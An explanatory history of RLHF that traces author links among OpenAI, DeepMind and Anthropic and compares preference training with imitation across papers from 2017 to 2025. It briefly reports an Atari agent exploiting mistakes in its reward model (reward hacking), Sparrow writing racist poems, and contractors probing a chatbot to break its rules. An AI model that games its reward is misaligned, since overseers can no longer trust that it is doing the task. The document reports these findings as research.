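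WebGPT was closely tied to earlier work through its authors. The podcast TalkRL lists eighteen, including Wu and Long Ouyang, who had both worked with Christiano on the 2020 summarization paper. The last one listed is John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI, invented PPO, and had worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Christiano and Amodei.

### DeepMind before and after Irving

DeepMind's researchers continued the Atari work with OpenAI. In November 2018, Borja Ibarz and five co-authors, including Leike, Legg, Amodei and Irving, combined comparisons with demonstrations. An agent first learned from recordings of a person playing, which avoided a long initial period of random behaviour, and then improved using a reward model trained on comparisons. In seven of nine games, it beat an agent that only imitated the recordings. The researchers also found games in which the agent exploited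 mistakes in the reward model.

In the same month, Leike and colleagues set out a research agenda for what they called reward modelling. Like the 2017 method, it separates learning what the user wants from learning how to achieve it. The agenda added recursive reward modelling, for tasks that are too hard for the user to judge alone. The user trains other agents to help with the judging, and trains those agents in the same way. Someone evaluating a long novel might have one agent summarise the plot and another check the grammar. Martic and Legg were co-authors, so all three DeepMind researchers who worked on the 2017 paper also worked on this one. The paper was a proposal and included no new experiments on language.

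DeepMind's language systems trained with RLHF came in 2022, after Irving had moved there. He led its scalable alignment team and told Filan that he had "carried that forward at DeepMind", referring to the language work he had begun with Christiano and Amodei.

One of these systems was GopherCite. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, to answer questions and support each answer with an exact quotation from a web page. Irving told Filan that this grew out of OpenAI's work on summarization. The team there had chosen that task because it seemed that a labeler could judge a summary by looking only at the article, but good summaries often explain jargon or convert currencies, which takes information from elsewhere. With GopherCite, people could ask about anything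 and the model would find the evidence they needed to check its answer. Irving also saw the quotations as a component for debate, where arguments have to end in facts that a person can verify.

No author of the 2017 paper worked on GopherCite, but Menick and colleagues say that their fine-tuning follows that paper and OpenAI's two summarization papers. They add that people had been developing the general idea for over a decade, and cite Akrour and colleagues. OpenAI had started by paying people to write example answers. Menick and colleagues instead gave Gopher a few examples in its prompt, had it generate tens of thousands of answers, and kept about 5,000 that people rated highly. They fine-tuned Gopher on these, trained a reward model on about 33,000 rated pairs, and optimised against it with a KL penalty. They went through the cycle of collecting ratings and retraining six times.

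They also accepted training data only from contractors who agreed with the researchers on at least 85% of a set of test comparisons. At OpenAI, Irving had seen the labelers for Ziegler and colleagues reward copying, which the researchers did not want. He told Filan that the more often researchers go back and forth with raters to improve the data, the better the results. Having someone with that experience probably helped, though a newcomer could have learned the same lesson from the published papers.

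People judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The percentages that passed both tests were:

| System | Factual questions | "Explain like I'm five" questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, one answer | 50 | 36 |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 61 | 46 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 64 by the reward model | 80 | 58 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of several by the reward model | 75 (of 64) | 67 (of 16) |

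The reward model helped a great deal, but reinforcement learning helped less consistently. With about 120 questions of each type, the gap between 80% and 75% could easily be chance. The system also used the reward model's score to decide when to answer "I don't know". When it attempted only the 70% of questions with the highest scores, over 90% of its answers to factual questions passed. These methods did not make the model more truthful on a test of common misconceptions, because a quotation can support a false claim.

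DeepMind and OpenAI trained GopherCite and WebGPT to quote web pages at nearly the same time, and Menick and colleagues at DeepMind call the OpenAI work partly concurrent. The quotations look like a small multiple discovery, but this does not make the underlying method one, because both teams started from the same earlier research on human feedback.

### What Sparrow added

In September 2022, DeepMind introduced Sparrow, a chatbot built from the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes the chatbot and lists Irving last among its 34 authors, a position that often goes to a senior researcher.

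Researchers had previously asked people mostly which output they preferred overall. Glaese and colleagues also wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening", and asked people about each one separately. They showed a contractor one rule, and the contractor tried to get the chatbot to break it and then reported whether it had. This method, which they called adversarial probing, produced examples of failures that would rarely occur in ordinary conversations.

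They trained two kinds of reward model from this. One scored responses by how much people would prefer them. The other took a conversation and a rule, and estimated the probability that the chatbot had broken the rule. When Sparrow chose between several possible responses, it combined them:

score = exp(p) / (exp(p) + exp(a)) × (geometric mean of the probabilities that the response follows each rule)

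where p is the response's preference score and a is the average preference score. Suppose there are only two rules. A response of average quality that has a 90% chance of following each gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Another response has a preference score 2 points above average, so its first factor is 0.88. But if it has a 90% chance of following one rule and only a 10% chance of following the other, the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 and the score is 0.26. People would like it better, but Sparrow would choose the safer response. During reinforcement learning, the system used a simpler combination that added the preference score to the average rule score.

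Sparrow could also search the web, and labelers saw its answer alongside the passage it had used. For training, it held conversations in which it played both the user and the assistant. The basic procedure was not the researchers' own, but they found their own way to fit the policy, the reward models and the original model in memory together. They changed only the top layers of Chinchilla, so that the models could share the rest.

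When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, people found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. When people tried to make it break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. Training on preferences alone had made the chatbot more popular but also more likely to break rules, and adding the rule scores reduced the rule-breaking. The training did not help with some rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had limited how much data they collected on sensitive topics to protect the contractors.

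Irving described another failure in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Sparrow had become fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. The team then trained it on some poetry, and it readily wrote racist poems.

### Anthropic

Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees, according to Fortune (2023). Brown was another founder, so two of the 2017 paper's six authors helped start the company. So did Jack Clark, whom the paper thanks for reading a draft.

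Anthropic's first paper on the subject came out in December 2021. Amanda Askell and colleagues wanted a general assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. DeepMind soon borrowed these goals for Sparrow, replacing "honest" with "correct". Askell's team began with a long prompt containing examples of good conversations. Because a prompt takes up space in every conversation, they also trained the model to answer as if the prompt were there, a method they called context distillation. They then compared ways of learning from human judgments and found that a model trained to rank outputs did much better than one trained to imitate good outputs, especially at larger sizes. They used the ranking models to choose between candidate answers and left reinforcement learning for later.

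Yuntao Bai and colleagues took that step in April 2022. Contractors chatted with the model on any topic and saw two possible replies at each turn. They picked the better reply in conversations about helpfulness and the more harmful one in conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, which gave the researchers examples of what to avoid. The researchers trained a single reward model on all these choices and used PPO to train the assistant against it. Glaese and colleagues contrast this single reward model with their own separate rules.

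Bai and colleagues retrained the reward model and the assistant about once a week on fresh feedback. Amodei and Brown had worked on the 2017 paper and on Ziegler and colleagues' paper, both of which also involved collecting comparisons during training. But retraining a general assistant every week was closer to how a company would maintain a product.

The training improved large models on almost all standard language tests but made small models worse. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, because a model that refuses everything is harmless but useless. Bai and colleagues also found that the predicted reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model. Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes about four times the divergence.

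### One family of papers

The table leaves out the university work and shows how closely the papers from the three labs are related.

| Paper | Date and lab | People shared with earlier papers | New technical step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | June 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind | | Deep networks for both policy and reward model |
| Ibarz and colleagues | November 2018, DeepMind and OpenAI | Leike, Legg, Amodei | Demonstrations combined with comparisons |
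| Leike and colleagues | November 2018, DeepMind | Leike, Martic, Legg | Proposal for agents that help with judging |
| Ziegler and colleagues | September 2019, OpenAI | Christiano, Brown, Amodei, Irving | Fine-tuning a general language model |
| Stiennon and colleagues | September 2020, OpenAI | Christiano, Amodei, Ziegler, Wu | Closer supervision of labelers |
| Wu and colleagues | September 2021, OpenAI | Christiano, Leike, Ouyang, Lowe | Judging long texts in stages |
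| Askell and colleagues | December 2021, Anthropic | Amodei, Brown | Context distillation |
| Nakano and colleagues (WebGPT) | December 2021, OpenAI | Wu, Ouyang | Web browsing with quotations |
| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | March 2022, OpenAI | Christiano, Leike, Lowe, Askell | Training on customers' prompts |
| Menick and colleagues (GopherCite) | March 2022, DeepMind | Irving | Starting from prompted answers, exact quotations |
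| Bai and colleagues | April 2022, Anthropic | Amodei, Brown, Askell | Weekly retraining of a general assistant |
| Glaese and colleagues (Sparrow) | September 2022, DeepMind | Irving, Menick's co-authors | Separate rules and targeted probing |

Eight of the eleven later papers have at least one author from the 2017 team. The other three, WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow, each have at least one author who had already written a paper on human feedback with a member of that team. WebGPT includes Wu and Ouyang, who had written with Christiano. GopherCite and Sparrow, the two DeepMind systems, include Irving, who had written with Christiano, Amodei and Leike.

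The wider test is somewhat unfair because the field is small, and after a few years most of its experts are linked through mutual collaborators. Irving was one of 34 people on Sparrow, and his name on the paper does not prove that the other 33 needed him. Even without shared authors, though, the DeepMind work would not have been independent, because Menick and colleagues state that they followed the OpenAI papers.

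Glaese and colleagues compare Sparrow with two other chatbots from 2022, Google's LaMDA and Meta's BlenderBot 3. Google and Meta also collected people's ratings, but they asked for scores instead of comparisons and did not use reinforcement learning. For LaMDA, Google relied on supervised fine-tuning and on choosing the best of several responses. Two systems are limited evidence, but they fit the view that developers outside OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would have used human judgments in some form without necessarily arriving at RLHF.

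### People and papers

One of Christiano's critics argued that Anthropic's use of RLHF is weak evidence of what other companies would have done, because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that Schulman would pretty obviously have done RLHF or something equally good, since he specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. The critic countered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the work if convinced that it would speed up commercial AI. The use of RLHF by a team with no connection to Christiano's would have been better evidence.

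The critic is right about Anthropic. Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that isn't in their papers. They know which problems are worth pursuing and which failures to expect, and they can convince a new employer to pay for labelers before anyone else has seen a reason to. The company that hires them does not have to discover any of this itself, so OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic should be treated as one case when counting discoveries.

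However, this is weak evidence of what would have happened if those people had worked on something else. OpenAI already had a team to invent RLHF, so it did not need a second one, and DeepMind could hire Irving instead of waiting for somebody to have the same idea. Without them, their jobs might have gone to others who would have worked on similar problems. Merton's forestalled discoveries present the same difficulty, except that here both hiring and publication can forestall a discovery.

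Imagining this history without the 2017 paper is different from imagining it without the people who wrote it, because several of them had reasons to do this work that did not depend on the paper. Christiano had been writing about the idea since 2015, and he and Amodei had discussed the problem of specifying goals in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* a year before the Atari results. Irving arrived at OpenAI with a stronger belief in language models than Christiano's. He told 80,000 Hours that he and Amodei had argued in 2018 or 2019 about whether good behaviour would carry over as models grew, with Amodei the more optimistic.

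Without the Atari experiment, these people would probably still have tried the method on language, perhaps a little later and with less confidence. The failed LSTM prototype suggests that they could not have succeeded much earlier. But the three labs' papers do not show who would have taken their place if they had all gone into other fields.

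## Experiments on what preference training adds to imitation

If nobody had developed RLHF, companies could still have paid people to write good answers and trained models to imitate them. The effect of the 2017 paper therefore depends partly on how much better RLHF works than imitation. If the difference is small, RLHF could have come years later with little effect on products.

An ideal experiment would start with two copies of the same pretrained language model and spend the same amount of human work on each. People would write example answers to train one copy and compare outputs to train the other. Neither of OpenAI's two main experiments, from 2020 and 2022, met this standard, but they still show what each method could do with the models of the time.

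### Summarizing Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, about two thirds of which concerned relationships. People who write long Reddit posts often add a short summary, and the supervised models learned to imitate these summaries from about 123,000 posts. Preference training then started from the supervised models and used 64,832 comparisons.

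The researchers collected the comparisons carefully. Before reading the post, a labeler read each summary and wrote down what it seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss once you know the story. The labeler then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

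Labelers compared the models' summaries with the ones the posters had written. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries 61% of the time, and those of a supervised model ten times its size 43% of the time, so on this task training on comparisons helped more than a tenfold increase in size. They preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries about 70% of the time, but these were also longer, and adjusting for length lowered the figure to about 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

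Stiennon and colleagues also tried the models on news articles, which neither the supervised Reddit model nor the RLHF model had learned to summarize. Labelers scored the results from 1 to 7:

| Source of the news summary | Average length in characters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model that imitated Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model trained on Reddit comparisons | 175 | 5.25 |
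| 6.7B model that imitated news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written news summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| Google's T5, fine-tuned on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

On news articles, the RLHF model nearly matched a model trained to imitate news summaries, even though its own summaries were much shorter. This suggests that it had learned something about good summaries in general from the comparisons, whereas the model trained to imitate Reddit summaries had mostly picked up the habits of Reddit users. But the test is odd, since copying an article's first three sentences beat everything else, including the human-written summaries.

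### How strong was the supervised model?

The main weakness of the experiment is that the two methods learned from different people. The supervised models imitated summaries that Reddit users had written at the end of their posts. The RLHF models learned from comparisons made by paid labelers, whom the researchers had trained and supervised for thousands of hours. Labelers gave the top mark to only 23% of the Reddit users' summaries, so a perfect imitator would have received it about that often. The larger supervised model received it 20% of the time and the larger RLHF model 45%.

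A fairer test would have compared RLHF with supervised models trained on good summaries written by the same labelers. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they could not afford to pay for those summaries. The difference between 61% and 43% therefore combines the effect of the method with the effect of better human data, and the two cannot be separated using these results. The results do show that RLHF can produce better summaries than the mediocre examples it starts from, which is valuable if good examples are hard to get.

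The experiment also says something about which parts of RLHF mattered. As an alternative to reinforcement learning, the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of many summaries from a supervised model, much as WebGPT later did with answers. At the same average reward, labelers judged these summaries to be about as good as those of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy had moved further from the starting model, though. For the best of N summaries, the KL divergence is

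log N − (N − 1)/N

which is about 3.2 when N is 64. The final RLHF policies had moved 14 and 18. So a company with a reward model but no reinforcement learning could have had much of the benefit, at the price of generating dozens of answers for every one it used.

The reward model was the harder part to replace. Choosing the best of many summaries by ROUGE stopped improving quality much earlier, and at a lower level, than choosing by any of the learned reward models. Given a correct summary and a version with the people's roles swapped, the larger reward model picked the correct one 97% of the time. Swapping the roles barely changes a summary's ROUGE score. The reward model also had flaws, such as a bias toward long summaries.

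Reward models also gained more accuracy from doubling the model's size (about 1.8 percentage points) than from doubling the number of comparisons (about 1.1). RLHF would therefore have been easier to develop a few years later, with larger pretrained models.

### InstructGPT at each stage

Ouyang and colleagues moved from one task to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for, and measured quality at each stage of training. They tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, then the supervised model they had made from it with about 13,000 demonstrations, and finally InstructGPT, which had also gone through RLHF. (The reward model had only 6 billion parameters, partly because training a larger one could be unstable.)

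They also gave the supervised model some competition from other kinds of imitation. FLAN and T0 are collections of academic language tasks that other groups had rewritten as instructions. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. Labelers then compared answers from the full-size models:

| Comparison | How often labelers preferred the first |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT or GPT-3 | 85% |
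| InstructGPT or GPT-3 with examples in its prompt | 71% |
| InstructGPT or the supervised model | 73% |
| InstructGPT or the FLAN model | 78% |
| InstructGPT or the T0 model | 79% |
| Supervised model or the FLAN model | 70% |
| Supervised model or the T0 model | 73% |

The third row comes closest to measuring what RLHF added to imitation in 2022. If the two models had been equally good, the figure would have been 50%. The better-known result, that labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3, is less relevant because that comparison combines the effect of RLHF with the effect of the demonstrations.

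The supervised model beat the FLAN and T0 models in the last two rows by about the same margin as InstructGPT beat the supervised model. It had learned from far fewer examples than FLAN and T0, but its examples were closer to what customers asked for. According to Ouyang and colleagues, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' requests, while the classification and question answering that dominate academic datasets made up about 18%. OpenAI concluded that academic tasks do not fully represent how people use language models. A developer with no idea of RLHF could have improved a model a great deal just by finding out what users wanted and paying people to demonstrate it. OpenAI collected most of its prompts from customers who were trying out an earlier version of InstructGPT, which had learned only from demonstrations.

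Win rates measure how often one answer is better, not by how much, so a model that is slightly better every time would win 100% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues describe the FLAN and T0 models as only slightly worse than the supervised model, despite the 70% and 73% win rates. Win rates also don't rank the models consistently. InstructGPT beat the supervised model a little more often than it beat GPT-3 with examples in its prompt, even though the researchers rank the supervised model higher, so a difference of two or three points is not meaningful here.

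The 73% could be too high or too low as an estimate of what RLHF adds. It could be too high because InstructGPT was trained with rankings for 33,000 prompts on top of the 13,000 demonstrations, and nobody tested how the supervised model would have done with the same amount of extra work. It could be too low because the supervised model had already gained from human preferences. The researchers chose its final version by its score from the reward model. They trained it for 16 passes through the demonstrations, although after one pass it was getting worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't seen, which is normally a sign to stop. Labelers preferred the results of the further training and the reward model scored them higher, an improvement that prediction error alone would not have shown. The researchers also used the reward model to choose the prompt for GPT-3, after two of them had each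 spent an hour looking for a good one.

In 2019, OpenAI's labelers rewarded copying and then rated the resulting model highly for it. That concern does not apply to InstructGPT, because the researchers also hired labelers who had supplied no training data, and this second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did.

Reinforcement learning took about twelve times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, but less than 2% of what OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3. Computing cost was therefore no great obstacle to either method for a company that could afford the pretrained model.

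### Average quality and bad answers

All of these preferences measure average quality. A company that releases a chatbot to the public also has to worry about rare answers that are false, offensive or dangerous, and the InstructGPT results look different for those.

Some of the labelers' tasks, such as summarizing a passage, require answers that use only information from the text provided. On these tasks, GPT-3 made up information 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%, but the supervised model did so less often than either. So imitation accounts for the improvement over GPT-3, and RLHF reversed part of it while making the answers more popular overall.

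Toxicity shows a similar pattern. Ouyang and colleagues had the models continue 1,729 passages from a collection that tends to provoke offensive text. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, no better without that instruction, and much worse when instructed to be toxic. The supervised model was the least toxic of the three, but labelers liked it least and its continuations fit the passages worst. The researchers suspect that it often wrote very little or produced broken text, which would make offensive output less likely.

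During training, labelers put helpfulness first, even when a user requested something harmful, so the reward model wasn't trained to penalise harmful responses. Labelers put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. These results therefore don't show that RLHF is bad at preventing harm. DeepMind's Sparrow is a better test, because its labelers judged rule-breaking separately, and preference training reduced it.

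InstructGPT hedged a lot, and the researchers think this is because its labelers followed instructions to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, but that the pumpkin might be completely obliterated.

### Two versions of GPT-3.5

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT. People who argue about how much RLHF mattered to ChatGPT often compare this model with its predecessor, text-davinci-002. According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, the older model was trained with supervised fine-tuning, and the newer one with PPO and a reward model. The comparison therefore appears to be between imitation and RLHF in two commercial products.

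Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 does not show what a company would have had without human ratings, because both models were trained using them. OpenAI called the older model's training FeedME, which a comment on *Update to mysteries of mode collapse* describes as fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on the model's own outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. This makes text-davinci-002 a product of preference training in the broad sense, so the comparison tests two ways of using people's ratings. The two models may also have differed in other ways, since OpenAI warned that it trained its models on the best data available at the time.

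Before OpenAI explained this, at least one outside observer mistook text-davinci-002 for an RLHF model. The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI sold some models under the InstructGPT name without training them with the reinforcement learning described in the InstructGPT paper.

Scale found that text-davinci-003 was better than the older text-davinci-002 at some things and worse at others. Scale had supplied OpenAI with the human feedback, so it had an interest in the result, but it reported unflattering numbers. When the prompt included four examples, the newer model classified 87.2% of 250 Yelp reviews correctly and the older one 91.6%, a difference of 11 reviews. Without examples, the newer model's accuracy was over 30% higher than the older model's, and about the same as the older model achieved with examples. The newer model was much better at writing poems that rhymed. It was also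 wordier, averaging 42 words when asked for a one-sentence summary, compared with 23 for the older model.

The classification results suggest that RLHF mainly saved users the trouble of writing examples. A programmer could supply four examples once and get good results from either model. Someone typing a question into a chatbot won't supply examples, so the difference between the models would matter more in a consumer product than in software for developers.

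If the two models were otherwise similar, the comparison supports the idea that RLHF had a close substitute, which was to collect ratings of a model's outputs and imitate the best ones. A company would still have had to think of asking people to rate its model, but that is a smaller step than inventing RLHF. DeepMind used the same method to get GopherCite started.

### LIMA and small sets of examples

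The supervised models so far learned from thousands of examples or more, but there were early signs that far fewer might be enough. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior* (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 on a small set of answers that reflected particular values. To check that the content mattered, the researchers fine-tuned control models on a set of similar size and style. Three people scored each of 120 answers per model size from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position. The models trained on the chosen values matched it best, and the effect grew with model size. The researchers wrote that they were surprised that such a small dataset worked so well. They had also used their evaluations to revise the dataset, so here too people's judgments of the outputs helped to improve the imitation.

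Chunting Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, made the strongest case for imitation in their 2023 paper *LIMA*. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than text-davinci-003's 65% of the time and GPT-4's 43% of the time. Zhou and colleagues argued that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style to answer in.

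LIMA's results do not show that RLHF was largely unnecessary. The comparison was not controlled, because the other models were built from different pretrained models. The 43% also includes ties, so judges preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases. And LIMA did without labelers partly because many of its 1,000 examples were popular answers from websites such as Stack Exchange, where users had already voted on them.

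Zhou and colleagues also acknowledged that their model was less robust than commercial products and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak response. It answered 80% of 30 sensitive prompts safely. That rate may be acceptable for a research model, but few companies would release a chatbot with it.

*LIMA* also appeared six months after ChatGPT. It shows what careful imitation could do with a 2023 model and knowledge of what a good assistant sounds like, neither of which researchers had in 2020.

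### Later comparisons

Later work has mostly favoured using both methods. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Robert Kirk and colleagues returned to the Reddit and news tasks and found that RLHF worked better than supervised fine-tuning on inputs unlike the training data, which fits the news results from 2020. But RLHF also made the model's outputs much less varied, so a model trained only by imitation may be more useful to someone who wants ten different ideas for a story.

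*Tülu 3* (2024), by Nathan Lambert and colleagues, gives separate results for each stage of a modern training recipe. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained their models directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. In a test of general instructions, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against a version of GPT-4 from about 12% to over 33%, but its average score on a set of safety tests fell from about 93% to 87%. InstructGPT had shown the same split between average quality and bad answers. Another language model supplied most of the preferences and judged the test of general instructions, so the experiment is better evidence about learning from comparisons than about learning from people.

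A 2025 paper comes closer to the ideal experiment because it uses the same answers for both methods. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Scott Geng and colleagues paired answers from a model with 3 billion parameters with answers from an even weaker one. Imitating weak answers can make a stronger model worse. But when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the 3-billion-parameter model's answers, it improved and performed about as well as *Tülu 3*. The difference between the two answers was useful for training even though neither was good enough to imitate.

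Demonstrations become harder to supply as models improve. When Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, its researchers found that the supervised model's answers were often as good as those its annotators wrote, and they shifted more effort to collecting comparisons. A company without RLHF could have improved its demonstrations in 2020 by hiring better writers, but by 2023 it would have been running out of writers who were better than the model.

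## Which developers adopted the method, and when

OpenAI published its method for training language models to summarize with RLHF in September 2020, and its method for training InstructGPT in March 2022. Developers who adopted RLHF after that were following published instructions, so they don't count as independent discoverers. Their adoption dates still show how keen they were to use RLHF once they only had to copy it.

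Google and Meta are the most informative cases, since both had large models and could afford labelers. None of the 2017 paper's six authors worked on the Google and Meta systems described here, though there was some connection, since Google and DeepMind have the same parent company. Published papers are an imperfect record of what companies did, because companies don't publish everything they try and a paper can come out months after the work.

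### Fine-tuning on existing datasets

Google first tried using existing data to make models follow instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 public datasets for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis and wrote ten instruction templates for each. They fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model to produce the correct answers, without anyone rating its outputs. The resulting model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples in its prompt, even though FLAN had not trained on tasks of the type being tested.

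A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) described T0, a model from an open collaboration in which 36 contributors from 24 institutions wrote the prompts. T0 matched or beat GPT-3, which was about 16 times larger, on 9 of 11 datasets.

In December 2022, Meta was still fine-tuning models to imitate correct answers. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, trained Meta's OPT models this way on about 1,500 tasks. The largest model's average accuracy on 14 standard tests rose from 61.4% to 68.2%. In a trial with a smaller model, they also made dialogue 0.5% of the training data. The average score on prompts without examples fell from 46.0 to 44.8, mainly because the model got worse at answering in a required format, such as a single word, so they left the dialogue out.

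All three groups graded their models mainly on tasks with answer keys. A developer aiming to do well on such tasks has little reason to ask people which of two answers they prefer, and RLHF had made InstructGPT worse on some tests of this kind.

### LaMDA's classifiers

Google described its chatbot LaMDA in January 2022, and the developers used people's ratings at several points. They started from a pretrained model that, according to the Google research blog post *LaMDA* (Cheng and Thoppilan, 2022), researchers across the company were also using for other projects; one of these was FLAN.

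For *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) first collected labels for a chatbot's replies. Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with the chatbot, and five other people judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. A reply earned each label if at least three of the five said yes. For example, "Me too" is a sensible reply to someone who says they love Eurovision, but it isn't specific, because it would fit almost any conversation. Crowdworkers held another 8,000 conversations to test safety, in some of which they deliberately tried to provoke bad replies, and three people checked each reply against a list of safety rules.

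The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the labels. They wrote each training example as text, giving the conversation, the reply, the name of a quality and a 1 or 0 in that order, and trained the model to predict the digit. The model could then estimate the probability that people would call a new reply sensible. Using the same network to write and grade replies saved computation because the network had already processed the text it was grading.

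In use, LaMDA generates several candidate replies and discards any with a predicted safety score below a threshold. It ranks the rest by

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

and sends the one with the highest score. Suppose reply A has probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and reply B has 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6. A scores 3.3 and B scores 3.6, so LaMDA sends B, even though B is less likely to make sense. If B had failed the safety check, LaMDA would have sent A.

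The labels also affected how LaMDA wrote. The researchers used the classifiers to grade 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining data, kept the 800,000 that scored well, and fine-tuned the model to imitate them. In a separate stage, LaMDA learned to look up facts by imitating crowdworkers who had researched its claims and rewritten its replies.

LaMDA is a product of preference training in the broad sense. Its classifiers serve as a reward model, and choosing the best candidate response achieves some of what reinforcement learning would, as it did in the summarization experiments of Stiennon and colleagues.

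Little evidence suggests that Google's researchers took LaMDA's design from OpenAI. Generating several replies and ranking them came from Meena, a Google chatbot from 2020, and Thoppilan and colleagues credit earlier chatbot research for detecting unsafe replies separately. Their 109 references include neither the 2017 paper nor OpenAI's two summarization papers. They do cite WebGPT, but describe it as learning to imitate people and don't mention its reward model. Since the OpenAI papers were public, LaMDA cannot be a strictly independent discovery, but it is still the best evidence that a large company would have trained a chatbot on human judgments without the 2017 paper.

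The results also gave Google little reason to look for another method. People judged 92.3% of LaMDA's replies sensible, and Thoppilan and colleagues thought a model without fine-tuning might have to be hundreds of times larger, or more, to match this. LaMDA remained well below human level on safety and on supporting its claims with sources. For future work, the researchers planned to collect many more labels for the classifiers and did not mention reinforcement learning.

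### BlenderBot 3

Meta's researchers knew about RLHF. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022) cites InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant, and lists ranking possible responses as one way to collect feedback. The researchers preferred to put their chatbot on a public website and learn from its users, because paid crowdworkers were costly and might not want the same things as the public.

BlenderBot 3 works in steps. It decides whether to search the web, writes a query, picks out a useful passage and then writes a reply. In tests on two earlier chatbots, people marked replies as good or bad, said which step had gone wrong, and supplied a better query, passage or reply. The researchers then compared ways of using this feedback, measured by the percentage of replies that people considered good:

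| Feedback used | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 49.3 |
| Good/bad ratings, to choose among replies | 36.1 | 53.7 |
| Good/bad ratings, to guide each word | 37.8 | 55.5 |
| Better replies, to imitate | 40.3 | 52.2 |
| Corrections to individual steps, to imitate | 42.0 | 56.7 |
| Corrections to steps, plus ratings to guide each word | 47.0 | 59.1 |

DIRECTOR guides the choice of each word by combining the language model's probability for the next word with a classifier's estimate of whether that word would lead to a bad reply. It worked best when combined with corrections. The released chatbot, BlenderBot 3, learned from corrections but did not use DIRECTOR, and a separate classifier blocked unsafe replies.

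This comparison helps explain Meta's choice. Imitating corrections to individual steps beat both uses of ratings on their own, so in August 2022 Meta's team could reasonably have thought it had found something better than a thumbs up or down. Shuster and colleagues did not include reinforcement learning in the comparison, so it doesn't show how well RLHF would have done.

### Universities and open-source groups in 2022

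Some academic and open-source groups were more interested in reinforcement learning but had less money for human judgments. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000 and adds that buyers throw away much of the first batches. That is a recent figure for industry, and small studies cost far less, but few universities could have collected data on that scale.

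In May 2022, Ximing Lu and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published *Quark*, a method for making a model less toxic or repetitive. The model writes many texts, and an automatic scorer grades them. The researchers sort the texts into bands by score, put a band label in front of each, and train the model to imitate all of them. When given the label for the top band, the trained model writes text like its highest-scoring samples. Lu and colleagues kept a KL penalty and reported better results than with PPO.

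Rajkumar Ramamurthy and colleagues released the software library RL4LMs in October with a paper called *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?* Their experiments mostly used automatic measures of quality as rewards. As the title suggests, language researchers still disagreed about whether reinforcement learning was worth the trouble.

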